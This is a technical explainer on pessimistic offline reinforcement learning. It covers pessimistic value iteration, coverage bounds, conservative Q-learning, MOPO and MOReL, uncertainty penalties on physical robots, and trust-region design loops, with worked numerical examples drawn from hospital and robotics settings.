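### How errors pass backwards through a sequence

For a sequence of decisions, the learner usually calculates values from the last step to the first. At the last step, an action's value is its expected reward. At earlier steps, it is the expected reward plus the value of the next state, which is the value of the best action there. Taking this maximum can introduce overestimates. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the learner can select an action that isn't in the record because a neural network happens to assign it a high value and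 no data correct the mistake.

Suppose the hospital first sends each patient to one of two wards. The left ward has a well-tested treatment that succeeds 60 percent of the time. The right ward has a well-tested one that succeeds 40 percent of the time and fifty others, each tried once, whose true success rate is 30 percent. At least one of the fifty succeeded in its only trial, so a hospital that goes by the best observed average values the right ward at 1.0 and sends everyone there. Neither a million records of patients entering the right ward nor a penalty on uncertainty about the first decision would correct this, because the error comes from the treatments given later. The hospital has to subtract the margins from the treatments' averages before it compares the wards, which lowers the right ward's value to about 0.38 and the left ward's to 0.58.

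These errors can add up over a long sequence. If taking the maximum adds an error of 0.3 at each of 20 steps, the estimate at the start is 6 too high.

Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, build the correction into every step. Their algorithm, pessimistic value iteration, handles problems with H steps and rewards between 0 and 1. Starting at the last step and working back, it calculates for each state s and action a

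Q̂_h(s, a) = estimate of [reward + V̂_{h+1}(next state)] − Γ_h(s, a).

Here h is the step number, V̂_{h+1} is the value already calculated for the next step (zero after the last), and Γ_h(s, a) is the margin. The algorithm limits the result to between 0 and H − h + 1, the largest total reward possible from the remaining steps. The policy takes the action with the highest Q̂_h, and that highest value becomes V̂_h(s), which the algorithm uses in the calculation for the previous step.

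When states and actions are few enough to list in a table, the margin is β/√(N + 1), where N is the number of times the record contains that action in that state at that step, and β sets the level of caution. For larger problems described by numerical features, the margin has the same form as the uncertainty formula that Zhang and colleagues applied to reward models.

### Where the loss comes from

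The loss is the value of the best policy, π\*, minus the value of the learned policy, π̂. Jin and colleagues split it into three parts. Let ι_h(s, a) be the amount by which Q̂_h(s, a) falls short of the correct expected value of the reward plus V̂_{h+1}. It is negative when Q̂_h is too high. Then

loss = −Σ E_π̂[ι_h] + Σ E_π\*[ι_h] + Σ E_π\*[Q̂_h(s_h, π\*) − Q̂_h(s_h, π̂)],

where the sums run over the H steps, and E_π̂ and E_π\* are averages over the states and actions that each policy would meet.

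The first part, spurious correlation, is the overestimation along the learned policy's path. It tends to be large because the policy and the errors come from the same record, so the policy favours actions that were lucky in it. The second part, intrinsic uncertainty, is the underestimation along the best policy's path. That path does not depend on luck in the record. The last part, optimization error, compares the estimated values of the two policies' actions, and it cannot be positive if the learned policy always takes the action with the highest estimated value.

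This is how the three parts add up in the example of the 51 treatments, if A's true success rate is also 0.60.

| Rule | Spurious correlation | Intrinsic uncertainty | Optimization error | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best average | 0.70 | 0 | −0.40 | 0.30 |
| Lower confidence bound | −0.02 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |

If every margin is at least as large as the error it covers, Q̂_h is never too high. The spurious correlation is then zero or negative, and only intrinsic uncertainty can cause a loss. Jin and colleagues' main theorem follows:

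loss ≤ 2 Σ E_π\*[Γ_h(s_h, a_h)].

The factor of 2 appears because the original estimate may be too low by Γ, and the algorithm subtracts another Γ. In the hospital example, the limit is 2 × 0.02 = 0.04. The theorem's bound holds with probability 1 − ξ, where ξ is the allowed chance that any margin fails.

### Why the record needs to cover only one good policy

The bound sums the margins only over the states and actions that the best policy visits. Large margins on other actions don't loosen it, because they only make those actions less likely to be chosen. Without pessimism, the learner would need accurate estimates for every action, since a single large overestimate could lead it to choose a bad one.

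In the tabular case with deterministic transitions, each step on the best path adds β/√(N + 1) to the sum, where N is the number of times the record contains that step's state and action. Having four times as many records of the best actions roughly halves the bound, while a million extra records of bad actions hardly change it.

The record doesn't have to contain the best policy's full sequence of decisions. Suppose a task takes 20 yes-or-no decisions, which the people in the record made at random. Any particular sequence of 20 has about a one-in-a-million chance, but the correct decision at each step appears in about half of the recorded sequences. If the state contains everything that matters for what happens next, the learner can combine good decisions from different sequences. It can therefore also do much better than the people who produced the record. Jiang and Xie contrast this with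 importance sampling, which reweights entire recorded sequences and can need an amount of data that grows exponentially with the number of steps.

Rashidinejad and colleagues measure coverage with a coefficient C\*, the smallest number for which

d\*(s, a) ≤ C\* μ(s, a)

in every state s and for every action a. Here d\* is the share of its time that the best policy spends in that state taking that action, and μ is the share of the record with the same state and action. C\* is 1 when the record matches the best policy exactly. If the best policy takes some action 10 percent of the time and the record contains it only 0.1 percent of the time, C\* is at least 100. It is infinite if the record lacks an action that the best policy needs.

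Shi, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Pessimistic Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, show how coverage affects the amount of data required. To get within a small ε of the best policy, even an ideal algorithm needs a number of recorded steps that grows in proportion to

H⁴SC\*/ε²

in the worst case, where S is the number of states. Doubling C\* doubles the requirement, halving ε quadruples it, and doubling the number of decisions multiplies it by 16. The simplest of their two pessimistic algorithms has a guarantee that grows with H⁶ instead of H⁴, so doubling the number of decisions multiplies its requirement by 64. A more elaborate version matches the ideal rate, apart from logarithmic factors.

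Jin and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can avoid intrinsic uncertainty on every problem. Their upper and lower limits differ by a factor that includes β, which grows with the number of features and steps. These are worst-case results, so they do not show that pessimism gives the best policy on a typical record.

### Copying the record instead

Imitation learning copies the recorded decisions and ignores the rewards. If C\* is below 2 for a single decision, the best action makes up more than half of the expected record, so the learner can choose the most frequent action. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that the expected loss then shrinks exponentially. With C\* at 1.5, it is at most 0.003 after 100 recorded decisions and below 0.00001 after 200. For the lower confidence bound method, the guaranteed limit on expected loss shrinks only like 1/√N, where N is the number of recorded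 decisions.

Copying the most common choice in the record can do better than pessimism. Suppose the record contains 600 trials of treatment A and 300 of treatment B, whose true success rates are 0.50 and 0.48. With 95 percent joint margins, pessimism subtracts 0.060 from A's average and 0.085 from B's. Chance variation in the averages will still lead it to choose B about 10 percent of the time, whereas copying always selects A. Choosing B lowers the success rate by only 0.02. If B were much worse, its average would rarely be high enough for pessimism to choose it.

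Copying requires the designer to know that people usually made the best choice. If the 600 trials had been of the worse treatment, copying would select it however poor its results were. The lower confidence bound also takes rewards into account, so it can select the better treatment even when most of the recorded decisions were bad.

The size of the margin determines which of these approaches the rule resembles. With no margin, the learner picks the action with the highest average reward, but with an enormous margin it picks the most frequent action because differences in reward no longer affect the choice. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that for a single decision, no fixed setting of the margin achieves the best rate both when C\* is below 2 and when it is larger.

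This disadvantage disappears when the learner must choose an action in each of several states, as in most real applications. They show that the lower confidence bound there does about as well as imitation on a nearly expert record and adjusts to worse records without needing C\* as an input. They conjecture that the same is true for sequences of decisions, but their proof leaves a gap for records that are good but not nearly perfect.

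### When the margin does not bound the error

All of these guarantees depend on margins that bound the error. The main theorem requires this for every state, action and step at once, because maximizing tends to select any exceptions. In the hospital example, a margin of 0.30 on the treatments tried once would give one that happened to succeed a lower bound of 0.70, and it would be chosen over A. It also isn't enough for each margin to hold separately with 95 percent probability, since the margins could then fail for about 50 of 1,000 options.

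The proof also assumes that the recorded state and action determine the distribution of what happens next. If doctors gave a treatment mainly to patients who looked healthier, and the record leaves out how they looked, the treatment's average outcome is biased no matter how many trials the record contains.

Hoeffding's inequality gives a valid margin for independent trials of a listed option, but nobody has a comparable guarantee for the uncertainty estimates of a large neural network. For example, disagreement among Gleave and Irving's reward models was only weakly correlated with error. Subtracting such an estimate may improve a policy, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will.

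Margins that satisfy the theory can be too large to use. Take a table with 10 combinations of state and action, 10 steps and 10,000 recorded sequences, in which each combination occurs 1,000 times at each step. Jin and colleagues' formula for β contains a constant that they leave unspecified. If it is 1 and ξ is 0.05,

β = 10 × 10 × √ln(2 × 10 × 10 × 10,000/0.05) ≈ 418,

and the margin is about 13. The largest possible total reward is 10, so the algorithm sets every value to zero, all actions tie and the policy is arbitrary. A designer would have to shrink the margin to get a useful policy, and would then no longer have the proof that it bounds the error.

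Li, Ma and Srebro (2022), in *Pessimism for Offline Linear Contextual Bandits using ℓ_p Confidence Sets*, describe the same trade-off in terms of a set of plausible reward functions. The set must be large enough to contain the true function, but a larger set gives a weaker guarantee. The guarantee also depends on the set's shape. For single decisions with rewards that are linear in known features, they compare a family of shapes and find that a box, which gives each direction its own range, has a guarantee at least as good as any other shape in the family, up to logarithmic factors.

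### A guarantee relative to the record

If the hospital's record contains only mediocre treatments, pessimism will lead to a good choice among them. Rashidinejad and colleagues show that, for a single decision, choosing by the lower confidence bound performs nearly as well as any alternative the record covers well, optimal or not. This comparison excludes a treatment that nobody tried, even if its true success rate is 0.9. The result also doesn't show that the best covered treatment is safe enough to use.

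A designer cannot calculate C\* from the record, because it depends on the unknown best policy. But if the margins are valid, the value that pessimistic value iteration calculates for the starting state is a lower bound on what the learned policy will earn, and the designer can compare it with the average total reward in the record. In the example of the 51 treatments, the lower bound is 0.58 and the record's expected average is just under 0.60, so the calculation does not prove that always choosing A would improve on current practice. Steier (2026), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, recommends this standard for policies learned from hospital records, saying that nobody should deploy them without quantified confidence that they improve on the status quo.

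### When the model class is wrong

A margin calculated from the amount of data can shrink toward zero while the prediction error stays large. In the earlier dose example, a straight line through the origin misses the collapse in benefit at the maximum dose. For doses spread evenly between 0 and 1, the standard margin at the maximum dose is β√(3/N), which is 0.02 with 30,000 observations and β = 2. The lower confidence bound there is then about 0.975, but the true benefit is 0. More data would bring the bound even closer to the wrong prediction. The observations already extend to the maximum dose, so the error doesn't come from poor coverage.

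Jiang and Xie review a 1996 result showing that, when decisions come in sequence, repeated fitting can diverge even with unlimited data and a one-parameter model that can represent the true values. Suppose state 1 always leads to state 2, state 2 leads back to itself, and every reward is 0, so both states are worth 0. The model assigns a value of w to state 1 and 2w to state 2, which is correct when w = 0. Each step of delay reduces the value of future rewards by 5 percent. Because both states lead to state 2, the target value for both in each round of fitting is 0.95 × 2w = 1.9w. The model cannot give the two states equal values unless both are 0, so it can only approximate this target. If the record contains both states equally often, the closest fit multiplies w by 1.14. After 50 rounds, an initial w of 1 has grown to about 700.

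Theorists usually rule this out by assuming Bellman completeness, meaning that the model class can represent the result of one backward step from any function in the class. Jiang and Xie point out that a more flexible class may violate this assumption more badly, whereas in ordinary prediction a more flexible class can always fit the truth at least as well. If the class is only approximately right, the bound includes an approximation error that collecting more of the same data does not remove.

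As of 2026, Steier describes offline reinforcement learning with a wrong model class as poorly understood. No results yet show precisely how errors from the model, limited data and poor coverage combine. He suggests checking on held-out data whether the mismatch between each value and its one-step update grows with the length of the task, which can expose a poor model. However, Jiang and Xie explain that random variation in the next state inflates the simple estimate of this mismatch by an amount that depends on the value function being tested. The check also cannot detect errors for actions that the record doesn't contain.

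A correct model class may not be enough to learn efficiently from a fixed record. In *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage*, Liu, Snyder and Wei (2026) construct problems where learning takes an impractical amount of data even though the class contains the optimal value function, Bellman completeness holds and the record covers the best policy.

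In this construction, the first choice is between two actions with average rewards of 0.5 and 0.5 + Δ. The better action leads to a state where the familiar next move gives a reward of 1. The other leads to a state where the familiar move gives 0, and the learner can get 1 only by guessing correctly between two untried moves. The wrong guess gives −2. An optimal policy would pick the right move, so both states have an optimal value of 1, and the learner can't tell from the optimal values which state to avoid. The record lists separate steps, with so many intermediate states that the learner can rarely link the first choice to the state it eventually leads to. The learner must instead detect the small difference Δ in the first reward, which takes on the order of 10,000 samples when Δ is 0.01. Until then, a learner that picks its first action at random loses about 0.5 on average.

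This doesn't contradict Jin and colleagues' theorem, which assumes the margins are valid. In this construction, no method can calculate margins that are both valid and small from a smaller record.

Liu and colleagues also show that a pessimistic estimate of value can lead to a reckless decision. Suppose two reward functions fit the record. The first gives action x a reward of 1 and action y a reward of 0. The second gives x 0.49 and y 0.51. One common method selects the function whose best action has the lowest reward, which is the second, and then takes that function's best action, y. If the first function is true, the learner gets 1 less than it would have from x. Taking the worst case for each action separately gives x a value of 0.49 and y a value of 0, so the learner chooses x and gets at most 0.02 less than the best action would give. The lower confidence bounds in the hospital example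 also take the worst case for each action separately.

Some additional conditions make the problem learnable again, such as a clear gap in value between the best action and the others. Another is a penalty for departing from a reference policy, similar to the KL penalty in chatbot training. This penalty changes the goal, because the learner is now judged against the policy with the highest value after the penalty is subtracted. For this goal, Liu and colleagues show how much data conservative Q-learning, a widely used pessimistic algorithm, needs. Theirs is the first such result to cover problems too large to list in a table.

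## Algorithms for pessimistic offline reinforcement learning

Pessimistic value iteration needs a valid margin for every state and action, but nobody knows how to calculate one for a large neural network, so practical algorithms introduce pessimism in other ways. Some train the value estimates to be low for actions that are rare in the data. Others learn a model of the environment, train a policy in it, and reduce the reward wherever the model seems unreliable.

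### Lowering the value function

A Q-function, Q(s, a), estimates the total reward from taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on, with each reward multiplied by a factor γ (often 0.99) for every step of delay. Training fits Q(s, a) to the recorded reward plus γ times the Q-value of the action the policy would take in the next state. The policy may choose an untried action there, and if its Q-value is too high, the error can spread to earlier states, as it did with the hospital's two wards.

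Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add a penalty to the training loss. Conservative Q-learning, or CQL, minimizes

α(E_D[ln Σₐ exp Q(s, a)] − E_D[Q(s, a)]) + ½E_D[(Q(s, a) − target)²],

where E_D is an average over the record and the sum runs over all possible actions in a recorded state. The squared term is the ordinary fit to the targets. The logarithm is a soft maximum, a smooth function that stays close to the highest Q-value in the state, so reducing it pushes down whichever action looks best. The term after it raises the Q-values of recorded actions, and α sets the weight of both pushes.

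If an untried action has a Q-value of 10 and the recorded action has 5, about 99.3 percent of the downward push falls on the untried action, while the recorded action gets almost the full upward push. Once the recorded action's value is much higher than the other's, the two pushes on it nearly cancel, and the ordinary fitting term determines most of the update.

Kumar and colleagues first analyse a simpler loss with only a downward push. If α is large enough, every Q-value in a recorded state is then at or below the true value. Adding the upward push makes the estimates less pessimistic, but then only the average Q-value over the policy's own actions in each recorded state is guaranteed to be no higher than the policy's true value.

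This bound may not hold for the Q-value of a single action, because the corrections depend on the same kind of ratio as in conservative objective models. The loss raises the value of any action that the policy takes less often than it appears in the dataset.

The corrections also add up over time, so even a small α can make the estimates very pessimistic. With γ at 0.99, an average correction of −0.1 at every step lowers the estimated return by 10.

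The proof for the soft-maximum version requires the policy to change slowly compared with the Q-function. Kumar and colleagues therefore gave the policy a learning rate of 0.00003, while the rates they used for the Q-function included 0.0003. Their proofs cover Q-functions represented by tables, linear models and some neural networks, but not by deep networks in general.

"Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning" tests CQL on a simulated hopping robot, using three different datasets. CQL's estimates were below the policy's true value by 43, 11 and 7, and the simpler loss gave estimates that were too low by 151, 23 and 157. Taking the lowest estimate from 20 ordinary Q-functions overestimated the value by between about 2,500 and 885,000. Taking the minimum of an ensemble worked much better for reward models, whose errors do not feed back into their own training targets.

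CQL sets no explicit limit on the policy, but its penalty acts like one. Kumar and colleagues prove that the best policy under their loss maximizes

(estimated return) − (α/(1 − γ)) × (average divergence from the record),

where the divergence is the χ² measure that Huang and colleagues used to limit best-of-N. The return here is the one the policy would earn if the recorded transitions were the whole truth about the environment.

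### Penalizing imagined experience

CQL learns from recorded transitions alone. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, also train the policy on transitions that never happened. They first fit several neural networks to the record, each of which predicts a normal distribution for the next state and reward. The algorithm then starts from a recorded state, lets the policy choose an action, draws the next state from one of the networks at random, and continues for a fixed number of steps. Each imagined step earns the penalized reward

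r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λu(s, a),

where u estimates the model's error and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy on the results.

In the following example, the penalty changes a walking robot's choice between two three-step plans, with λ = 1 and no discounting. The dataset contains plenty of ordinary walking but almost no leaps.

| Step | Walk: reward | Walk: u | Walk: penalized | Leap: reward | Leap: u | Leap: penalized |
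|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Total | 3.0 | 0.3 | 2.7 | 6.0 | 4.1 | 1.9 |

The model predicts twice as much reward for leaping as for walking, but walking scores higher after the penalty. This prevents an accident if the robot would have fallen, but if the model was right about the leap, the robot gets 3 points less reward than it could have. The leap scores higher when λ is below about 0.79.

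MOPO's main theorem assumes that u is never smaller than the model's error and that λ is large enough to convert this error into lost reward. Let η(π) be the true expected return of a policy π, and let ε_u(π) be the total discounted uncertainty that π meets inside the learned model. The learned policy π̂ then satisfies

η(π̂) ≥ max over π of [η(π) − 2λε_u(π)].

The learned policy's return is at least that of any other policy minus twice that other policy's penalty. In the example, if walking has a true return of 3.0 and a penalty of 0.3, the learned policy's return is at least 3.0 − 2 × 0.3 = 2.4. The bound is useful when some good policy stays where the model is reliable. The learned policy can still go beyond the recorded data if the gain outweighs the uncertainty.

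The theorem can require a very large λ. With rewards between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.99, its most general version sets λ at 99. A u of 0.01 would then subtract 0.99 from the reward, which is nearly the largest possible reward for a step. Yu, Thomas and colleagues let the user choose λ, which gives up the guarantee.

MOReL, which Kidambi and colleagues published in the same year, uses a fixed uncertainty threshold instead of a sliding penalty. When an imagined transition exceeds the threshold, the episode ends in an absorbing state, which has a large negative reward and no exit. With a threshold of 1, the leap would end the episode at its first step, while walking would keep its full 3.0.

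The two designs fail in different ways. Under MOPO, a large enough predicted reward can outweigh any uncertainty penalty. If the model predicted a reward of 20 for the leap, the policy would take it. Under MOReL, the policy would still avoid the leap, provided the absorbing state is bad enough, but errors just below the threshold carry no penalty. MOReL also prevents the policy from crossing a short uncertain stretch to reach familiar states. Yu, Thomas and colleagues suggest that allowing such crossings may be an advantage of MOPO's softer penalty.

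### What the uncertainty term measures

MOPO's theory defines u as a bound on the model's error, but the implementation sets u to the largest standard deviation that any network in the ensemble predicts for the next state. This is not ensemble disagreement, although people often describe it that way. Benechehab, Thomas and Kégl (2024), in *Deep Autoregressive Density Nets vs Neural Ensembles for Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning*, say in one passage that MOPO relies on disagreement and give the correct formula in another.

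The same paper describes two alternative measures. One, which it credits to Kidambi and colleagues, is the largest difference between any two networks' mean predictions. The other is the standard deviation of the networks' pooled predictions, which combines predicted noise with disagreement between the networks. The table compares the measures for two networks that predict a single number.

| Situation | First network | Second network | Largest predicted deviation (MOPO) | Largest difference in means | Pooled deviation |
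|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The networks disagree | 1 ± 0.1 | 5 ± 0.1 | 0.1 | 4 | 2.0 |
| Both expect noise | 3 ± 2 | 3 ± 2 | 2 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Both are wrong (truth is 8) | 3 ± 0.1 | 3 ± 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |

MOPO's measure leaves out the disagreement between the two networks, the difference in means leaves out the noise, and the pooled deviation includes both without separating them. None of the three detects the error that both networks share.

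MOPO's measure, predicted deviation, nevertheless did well in its first tests. On two tasks that closely matched the recorded data, replacing it with disagreement made almost no difference. On two tasks that required the robot to go beyond the data, it gave returns about 12 percent higher than disagreement did. Removing the penalty sharply reduced returns on those two tasks. On the jumping task, the average fell from 4,017 to −981. The penalty isn't always necessary, though. On one of the easier tasks, the version without it did just as well (6,409 against 6,406).

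The researchers also tried using the model's true error as the penalty, which is possible only in a simulator. On the easier of the two tasks where they could test it, this raised the return from 6,406 to 6,984. On the jumping task, the return was 3,819, slightly lower than with MOPO's own measure. Better uncertainty estimates would therefore not have helped on every task.

Predicted deviation may work because, as Benechehab and colleagues point out, the simulated robots in this benchmark move deterministically. There is no real noise to predict, so any spread a network predicts must come from its poor fit or lack of data. In a noisy environment, the same measure would also penalize the noise.

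*Revisiting Design Choices In Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lu and colleagues, 2022) criticizes this whole family of algorithms for a gap between theory and practice. The theory relies on the distance between the model and the true dynamics, but implementations use one of many estimates of it, which researchers had seldom compared. According to Benechehab and colleagues, two of these estimates, the largest difference in means and the pooled deviation, were competitive when Lu and colleagues used them in MOPO.

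Benechehab and colleagues report that a single well-calibrated network can beat an ensemble on the same benchmark. Their network predicts the next state one number at a time and uses each prediction as an input to the next, so it can learn physical relationships such as the one between the sine and cosine of a joint's angle. Ordinary networks predict these values as if they were unrelated. The researchers conclude that good one-step calibration matters for the final policy. Calibration was a poor guide to uncertainty for Gleave and Irving's reward models, but human judgments are noisy in a way that a deterministic simulator is not.

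### The early benchmark results

Both algorithms became known for their results on D4RL, a collection of fixed datasets published in 2020. Its best-known tasks use three simulated robots, HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d, which earn reward for moving forward. The "random" datasets come from an untrained policy and the "medium" ones from a partly trained policy. A "mixed" dataset contains all the data one policy collected during training, and "medium-expert" combines data from a fully trained policy and a weaker one. A score of 0 matches random behaviour and 100 matches an expert.

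The next table shows the published scores averaged over the three robots. MBPO is the unpenalized algorithm that Yu, Thomas and colleagues adapted to make MOPO.

| Record | Imitation | CQL | MBPO | MOPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.5 | 17.7 | 14.6 | 20.2 |
| Medium | 23.9 | 60.5 | 15.3 | 29.4 |
| Mixed | 20.5 | 40.5 | 39.8 | 53.2 |
| Medium-expert | 51.4 | 90.7 | 24.4 | 43.9 |

The CQL scores come from a separate paper and fewer runs, so small differences mean little. The large differences depend on the type of data. MOPO did best on mixed records, where the variety of behaviour helps the networks learn the dynamics. CQL was far ahead on records from one or two competent policies. Yu, Thomas and colleagues suspected that the actions in the medium records varied too little for a model to generalize.

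The CQL paper reports gains of two to nine times over the next best offline method on tasks with a simulated hand, but these ratios need careful interpretation because most of the scores are very low. On a scale where an expert scores 100, CQL scored 4.4 on a hammering task learned from human demonstrations, compared with 1.5 for imitation. Imitation beat CQL on one of the hand tasks, by 56.9 to 40.3.

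The CQL paper's results table probably also contains a copying error, because each rival method has the same Walker2d score on the mixed dataset as on the medium-expert one. BRAC-v's medium-expert score is 0.9 there but 66.6 in the MOPO paper. CQL's 98.7 is still higher, but by much less than in the CQL paper's table.

CQL's advantage in Atari games was greatest when data were scarce. Trained on 1 percent of another agent's experience, it scored 14,012 on Q\*bert, while the best alternative scored 384. Trained on 10 percent, it won on three of five games and lost on the other two.

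MOPO's most distinctive result was learning tasks that its data did not demonstrate. Yu, Thomas and colleagues took data recorded while HalfCheetah learned to run and recalculated the rewards to favour jumping. The best recorded episode scored 1,809 under the new rewards, and MOPO's policy scored 4,017. In a second test, a four-legged robot learned to run at an angle of 30 degrees from data that showed it running straight ahead. At 45 degrees its return was close to the best in the data, but at 60 and 90 degrees it failed.

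### When caution costs too much

CQL's penalty depends on an action's relative frequency in the dataset rather than the number of examples of it. Adding random data can therefore make CQL penalize expert actions more heavily, even when the original data contained good evidence for them.

In a single decision between an expert action worth 1 and a random action worth 0, with α at 0.1 and both values known exactly, the policy with the highest penalized value depends on the expert action's share of the dataset. If that share is half, the policy always takes the expert action. If someone adds random data until the share is 10 percent, the policy takes the expert action only 55 percent of the time, and at 1 percent, only 6 percent of the time. A lower confidence bound would hardly change, because it depends on the number of expert examples, which stays the same.

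This calculation holds α fixed, and a neural network may behave differently. In Kumar and colleagues' experiments, CQL still performed fairly well when random data was mixed in with expert data. Its score fell from 104.8 to 92.5 on HalfCheetah and from 153.9 to 91.1 on Walker2d, and did not fall on Hopper. They tested only one such mixture per robot, which isn't enough to show how performance changes as the random share grows. A designer can easily check this by retraining with some of the worst data removed.

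MOPO's worst result was on Hopper's medium-expert dataset, half of which came from a fully trained policy. MOPO scored 23.7 there, while plain imitation scored 111.9 and MBPO, which has no penalty, averaged 56.0, though its runs varied widely. The theorem guarantees a policy nearly as good as the expert if the expert's path has low uncertainty, so either u was large along that path or it failed to bound the model's error. MOPO's low score relative to MBPO suggests that the penalty itself partly caused the poor result.

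Ni, Derman and Jain (2025), in *Long-horizon Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Conservatism*, question whether offline learning needs pessimism. Their agent keeps a range of plausible world models and maximizes its expected reward across them. It can also use its history since deployment to work out which model fits and adapt. In a simple choice problem, they show that this approach does well with low-quality data. A hospital using a pessimistic algorithm would never try the promising treatment with one success on record, but an agent with hundreds of patients still to treat might try it and learn from the result. Some patients may receive a bad treatment while the agent learns, so this approach suits settings where early mistakes are tolerable.

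### World models on real robots

Most of these tests used simulated robots. Li, Krause and Hutter applied MOPO's penalty to two physical robots, the four-legged ANYmal D and the humanoid Unitree G1, in *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025). They describe this as the first use of uncertainty-penalized offline learning with a world model for full-scale tasks on a physical robot. Earlier work, such as *Finetuning Offline World Models in the Real World* (2023), trained a model on data recorded from a real robot and then continued learning on the robot.

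The world model for ANYmal D takes the last 32 observations, sampled 50 times a second, and predicts the next one. Each prediction is then fed back in as an observation to predict the one after it. The network has five separate output layers that share all the earlier layers, and u is the variance among their mean predictions. Unlike MOPO's original measure, this u measures disagreement between predictions. The policy trains with PPO on imagined episodes of 100 steps, or two seconds of movement.

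Over such an episode, u rose along with the model's prediction error. This only partly supports the measure, because any estimate that grew with time would have shown a similar pattern. The penalty also has to distinguish reliable actions from unreliable ones at the same moment. In addition, the five output layers share most of their network, so an error in the shared part can affect all of them.

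The researchers trained policies for ANYmal D on a million transitions, varying the proportions of simulated and real data, and tested them on the physical robot.

| Policy | Score |
|---|---|
| Trained offline on 1,000,000 simulated transitions | 0.82 |
| 800,000 simulated, 200,000 real | 0.91 |
| 600,000 simulated, 400,000 real | 0.78 |
| 400,000 simulated, 600,000 real | 0.59 |
| Policy that collected the data | 0.79 |
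| Standard method, trained online in a tuned simulator | 0.88 |

The best offline policy clearly beat the policy that collected its data, but it beat the standard method by only 0.03, about the size of the reported variation.

More real data made the result worse because it replaced simulated data. The real robot had walked under a competent policy that rarely fell, so its data contained few failures from which the model could learn what to avoid. The real data also lacked information that the reward calculation needed and the simulator supplied, such as whether a foot was touching the ground. "Offline" here means that the policy learned from a fixed dataset, most of which came from a simulator.

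Whether the robots could walk depended on the penalty strength, λ. With λ at 0.2, they had unstable gaits and collided frequently, despite high imagined rewards. With λ at 2.0, they stood still or made small, useless movements. Setting λ to 1.0 worked. The usable range was narrow: in the accompanying training experiments, values up to 0.5 were too weak and values of 2.0 or more were too strong. Choosing λ by imagined reward alone would have favoured the weakest penalties, and choosing it without trials on the robot is a separate problem.

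In simulation, the new method beat CQL and the original MOPO on both walking robots, while CQL did reasonably well at moving a robot arm. The comparison with CQL changes both the underlying learning algorithm and the form of pessimism. According to the ETH Zurich project page, PPO has become the standard for legged robots, and methods like CQL, which rely on learned value functions, are hard to tune for them, for reasons researchers don't fully understand. CQL's poor results on the walking robots may therefore have more to do with its learning algorithm than with its form of pessimism.

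A policy can also fail because conditions change after training. *Policy-driven World Model Adaptation For Robust Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning* reports that small adversarial disturbances often make policies trained offline in a learned model perform much worse. The uncertainty penalty accounts for limited knowledge of the environment that produced the training data, but does not prepare the policy for changes in that environment.

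### Which method to use

Imitation should come first, because it is easy to run and gives a baseline score that more elaborate methods have to beat. On Hopper's medium-expert dataset, this comparison would have immediately shown that MOPO failed. CQL is the natural next step if the dataset contains competent behaviour and the designer doesn't want to build a dynamics model. Kumar and colleagues implemented it by adding only about 20 lines of code to existing algorithms.

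Using a dynamics model means training and checking the model as well as the policy. This extra work is worthwhile when the recorded data is varied or the new task differs from the recorded one. One-step accuracy is not enough for a long task, because small errors can compound over a simulated episode.

| Method | Suitable data | Main cost | Signs of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Mostly good decisions | Cannot use rewards to improve on the record | Mediocre behaviour when the record varies in quality |
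| CQL | Competent behaviour, possibly from several sources | Sensitive to α; tied to recorded transitions | Too cautious: values far below recorded returns, or a policy that copies the commonest actions. Too weak: values that keep climbing |
| MOPO | Varied behaviour, or a new task with old data | Several dynamics models and a choice of λ | A score below imitation, or imagined reward and u rising together |
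| MOReL | Varied behaviour, where one bad transition could be ruinous | Several dynamics models and a choice of threshold | Too strict: most imagined episodes end almost at once. Too loose: hardly any do, even for odd policies |
| Long-horizon world model with PPO | Legged robots, with a simulator to supply examples of failure | A large model, long imagined episodes and a narrow range for λ | Too cautious: the robot stands still. Too weak: high imagined reward but falls and collisions |

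## Design loops that trust the model only near measured points

Offline methods have to estimate where a model fails, because nobody can test their proposals. When new measurements are possible, the designer can find the failures directly. The optimizer searches only near an already measured design, within what numerical analysts call a trust region. The designer then measures the optimizer's proposal, and the result determines how far the next search may go.

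### The ratio test

Let x be the current design, f the true objective and m a model fitted to measurements around x. The designer looks for the step s that gives the highest m(x + s) without exceeding a radius Δ, measures f(x + s), and calculates

ρ = [f(x + s) − f(x)] / [m(x + s) − m(x)],

which is the measured improvement divided by the predicted improvement. A common textbook rule shrinks the region if ρ is below 0.25. If ρ is above 0.75 and the step went all the way to the edge, the rule doubles the region. Otherwise the size stays the same. A separate, lower threshold determines whether the loop moves to the new design or stays at the old one. In this example it is 0.1.

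| Step | Radius | Predicted gain | Measured gain | ρ | Move? | Next radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 0.6 | 0.15 | Yes | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.35 | 0.90 | Yes | 1.0 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 2.5 | −1.0 | −0.40 | No | 0.5 |

The first step improves the design, so the loop keeps the change, but the gain is so far below the prediction that the loop halves the radius. The designer refits the model with the new measurement. The second step reaches the edge of the trust region and the prediction is nearly right, so the loop doubles the radius. The third step makes the design worse, so the loop returns to the result of the second step and searches a smaller region.

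This test needs no estimate of uncertainty. In the earlier example of five reward models, every model gave response C a score of 3 although it was worth 0. No rule based on the scores could have detected the error, but a single measurement would have. As long as the measurement itself does no harm, the only loss from a bad prediction is one wasted measurement.

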